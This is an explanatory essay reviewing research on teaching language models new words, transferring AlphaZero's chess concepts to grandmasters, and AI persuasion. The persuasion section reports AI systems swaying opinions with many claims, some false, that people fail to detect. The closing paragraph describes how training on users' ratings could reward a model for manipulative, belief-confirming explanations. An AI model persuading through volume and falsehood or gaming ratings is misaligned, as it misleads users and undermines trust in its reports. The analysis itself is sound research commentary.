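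One of their reasons for proposing new words is that familiar ones encourage us to see human concepts in machines. In 2017 OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded everyone that the network's concept might differ from ours. New words also save time and can be combined into other words. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house whenever we mentioned one, and we couldn't form the word "houseboat".

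Models' concepts might become more like ours as the models improve, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will widen as machines surpass people. They cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts, and suggest that it reflected a pattern people hadn't recognised. This isn't conclusive, because a program could also find a surprising move by using familiar concepts and looking further ahead. People and machines might also share everyday concepts like "diamond" even if their concepts of Go strategy differ.

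Another objection is that we can describe any new concept in words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be true, but say the descriptions could be long and cumbersome. If so, new words would make it easier to talk about AI systems, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word by adding a token, initializing its vector as a copy of the one for "ensure", and training only the new token's vector. Prompts without the new word therefore work exactly as before.

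Each training example has a prompt x that contains the new word w, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. Training looks for the vector E that makes the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over E: average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

The loss L falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both become less likely, and in early experiments the model's text got worse as a result. The researchers therefore added a term that rewards making the preferred response more likely than it was before training.

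In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words." The researchers used 700 instructions for training, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote responses to them of the right length. On new instructions, ordinary Gemma never met the length limits. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words, it wrote 344. With the new word, many more responses were the right length. Gemma's new tiramisu recipe was long enough, but it listed ladyfingers as an ingredient and never used them.

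The second experiment dealt with Gemma's fondness for 5 and 7. Suppose one number from 1 to 9 is correct. A program that guesses at random finds it within n guesses with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69% for 10 guesses and over 99% for 40. Ordinary Gemma had only about a 20% chance after 100 guesses. A model that never said anything but 5 or 7 would have a chance of 2 in 9, or 22%. The researchers trained a word on general instructions, with responses that Gemini had written to differ from its earlier ones. Adding this word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

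Length and variety are human concepts, so these experiments show that people can teach a model a word. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" or "extremely not" whatever the word meant. Gemma gave the "extremely" responses an average score of 3.8 and the "extremely not" responses 3.2.

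The difference is small, although Gemma's strong tendency to give a score of 4 may have hidden a larger one. When asked for the second kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This shows that Gemma gives low scores to refusals, which we can already say in ordinary English. The experiments are stronger evidence that new words can control a model than that people need those words to understand it.

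### Asking the model what the word means

If a new word did capture something unfamiliar, people would need to find out what it meant. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a newer Gemma model words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked it twelve questions about each word. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a description.

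They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, and scored it by how much of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples it closed. For example, Gemma ordinarily averaged 42.9 sentences per response, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing Gemma's average down to about two sentences. The table also gives results for the most common synonym Gemma offered for each word.

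| Concept | New word | Description | Most common synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions worked almost as well as the words, even though the training examples never described what the words meant. But a description can have the right effect without being accurate. The one for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, but the word was meant to produce incorrect answers, not gibberish. Gemini may also have relied on how Gemma wrote its answers instead of what Gemma said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect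 that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

Some synonyms work on models even though they make little sense to people. In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma had a word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hardly anyone would guess that "lack" means "be brief". So this test shows whether a description works on a model, but showing whether it helps a person would take a prediction test like Kim and colleagues'.

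Another of the new words is closer to a concept that only a machine would have. It is used to prompt Gemma for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word, but only 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. This property has no everyday name, so it is a better candidate for a new word than brevity.

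### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a machine's concepts from examples, without having words for them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that were new to people but teachable, and found chess positions that illustrated them.

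Four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind, worked on puzzles based on the concepts. They first tried puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

The researchers measured these gains on very few puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 in total, or 12 to 16 per phase if the researchers divided them evenly. A gain of 6 points would then mean solving one more puzzle out of 16, and a gain of 42 points would mean solving five more out of 12. The study also had no control group that tried the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end.

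Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude in the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. The results support this reasonably well, but don't show how much players usually learn or whether the teaching improves their play in real games.

AlphaZero can't talk, but Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could. It would work out which concept a player had almost grasped, choose suitable puzzles, and answer questions. A good test of whether modeling each player helps would be to compare this tutor with one that gave every player the same puzzles and explanations.

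### Conveying uncertainty

Users also need to know how far to trust what a model tells them. Ideally, about 80% of the answers that users think are 80% likely to be right would be right. This can fail because the model is overconfident or because users misread it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of being right and says "probably", but users take "probably" to mean 80%. They will trust the answer too much even though the model isn't overconfident. To detect this, researchers have to ask users how likely each answer is to be right and compare their estimates with how often such answers are right.

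*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a large study of persuasion, provides some indirect evidence. People chatted with a human or an AI system that was trying to change their mind, and an automated system then checked the facts in the conversations. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. The AI systems hedged less than the human persuaders, but they also used fewer words that emphasise certainty.

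The study suggests that people are bad at noticing when a fluent partner is wrong, so a user's feeling of having learned something is poor evidence that an explanation was good. It doesn't show how well these systems convey doubt when someone asks for an explanation, because they were trying to persuade people.

### When the explainer wants to persuade

Understanding a listener is as useful for persuading them as for teaching them. A tutor who knows what someone hasn't heard can decide what to explain, and a salesman can use the same knowledge to decide what to leave out. In the game about policy proposals, o3 was much better than people at using this kind of information when the researchers provided it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI systems persuade people mostly through something simpler than modelling their individual minds.

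In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters. These debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

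| Persuader | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

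The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced their checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so extra claims seem to help even when they are false.

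Modelling the listener might still have contributed. A limit on length also leaves less room to tailor an argument, and a correlation across 13 groups can't establish the cause. But other results suggest that a personal approach mattered less than information. The limit lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt by only 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

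Hackenburg and colleagues point out that making more claims may increase the chance that one of them convinces the listener. If so, making many claims can partly replace having a user model. A persuader who knows nothing about you can try 37 arguments instead of the one good argument they would need if they knew that you care about hospital waiting times.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier campaigns. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude increased it by about 21p. The researchers had told Claude to use concrete facts about what donations achieve. They didn't test a version of Claude whose replies were limited in length and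 speed, so we don't know whether volume explains this result too. People rated Claude higher on everything from emotional appeal to helping them plan a donation, perhaps partly because they felt convinced in general.

When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But people may talk to chatbots many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future studies should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effects.

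This makes persuasion a serious danger even without user models, but doesn't show how much worse user models would make it. Researchers could test that by having an AI system present the same number of claims to each listener, chosen either for that listener or for somebody else. If the claims chosen for the listener persuaded people more, the difference would measure the effect of tailoring.

A model trained to explain could also learn to persuade, without anyone intending it. If developers train it on users' ratings of how clear its explanations are, they reward it for making people feel that they understand. Flawed labels can similarly reward a human simulator for telling the vault's owner what she would believe anyway. Developers could instead reward explanations that help users predict what the model will do next. That would be slower and more expensive, but false explanations would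 usually score badly, even if they were confident and fluent.
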